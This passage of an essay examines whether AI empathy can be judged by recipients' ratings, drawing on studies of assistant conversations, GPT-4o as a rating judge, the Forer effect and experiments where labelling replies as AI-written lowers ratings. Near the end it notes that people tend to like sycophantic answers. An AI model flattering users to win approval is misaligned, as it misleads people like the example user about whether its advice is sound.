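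Conversations with even one poor reply scored about 0.66 points lower overall, after controlling for the model, the topic and the user's characteristics. Studies that rate single replies can't detect this, because an assistant that gives nine excellent replies and one obtuse one would still get a high average.

Suh and colleagues also had GPT-4o read the conversations and predict the users' ratings on a five-point scale. It was exactly right 49 per cent of the time, compared with 47 per cent for always guessing "very good". It could partly tell better conversations from worse ones, with a rank correlation of 0.37. Users often wanted something they never mentioned, such as a video or a follow-up question. An outside judge can't see such wishes in the text, so a model that agrees with experts about empathic writing may still predict poorly whether the person felt understood.

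The assistants ran on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, which are now very old, and current assistants with memory would probably do better on continuity. The conversations averaged only ten turns, and most participants had a favourable view of AI. The ratings of contextual understanding covered only what users had typed in that conversation. Nobody has run a similar study comparing an assistant that has read someone's messages for years with a person close to them, such as a sister.

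### What a recipient can and can't judge

Ana is the best judge of whether a reply comforts her, even if a machine wrote it. Penn State quotes Wenger as suggesting that AI empathy may be most valuable when there is no human to turn to, which might be the case at three in the morning.

People can misjudge whether anything has understood them. In 1948 the psychologist Bertram Forer gave 39 students a personality test, then gave them all the same description, taken mostly from an astrology book, and told each student it was their individual result. On average they rated its accuracy at 4.26 out of 5. They felt understood, though Forer hadn't used their answers. Someone who holds the recipient-based view, that empathy depends on whether the recipient feels understood, could say that Forer showed them empathy, but that is hard to believe. To avoid that conclusion, they must require that the giver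 really understands, which makes the recipient's feeling only evidence of empathy, and sometimes poor evidence.

The label experiments raise another difficulty for the view that only the recipient's experience counts. On that view, a company could make its assistant more empathic by claiming that a person wrote the replies. A defender might accept this and say that the lie is wrong for other reasons, but the recipients would disagree. Howcroft and colleagues cite a finding from online emotional-support chats, where people rated replies written with AI more highly than purely human ones until they learned that AI was involved. Since the words had not changed, these people must have thought they were judging the writer too.

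Ratings can't be used to show that the writer's inner life is irrelevant, because the raters clearly think it matters. Their belief doesn't prove that the writer has to feel anything, since people could be wrong about what they need from one another.

Ratings given straight after a reply also can't show whether it helped. People tend to like sycophantic answers, and Ana may not know until spring whether the advice she found kind was any good. She couldn't tell from a kind reply whether the assistant knew that her father hadn't heard about the operation, and would find out when it next wrote to him.
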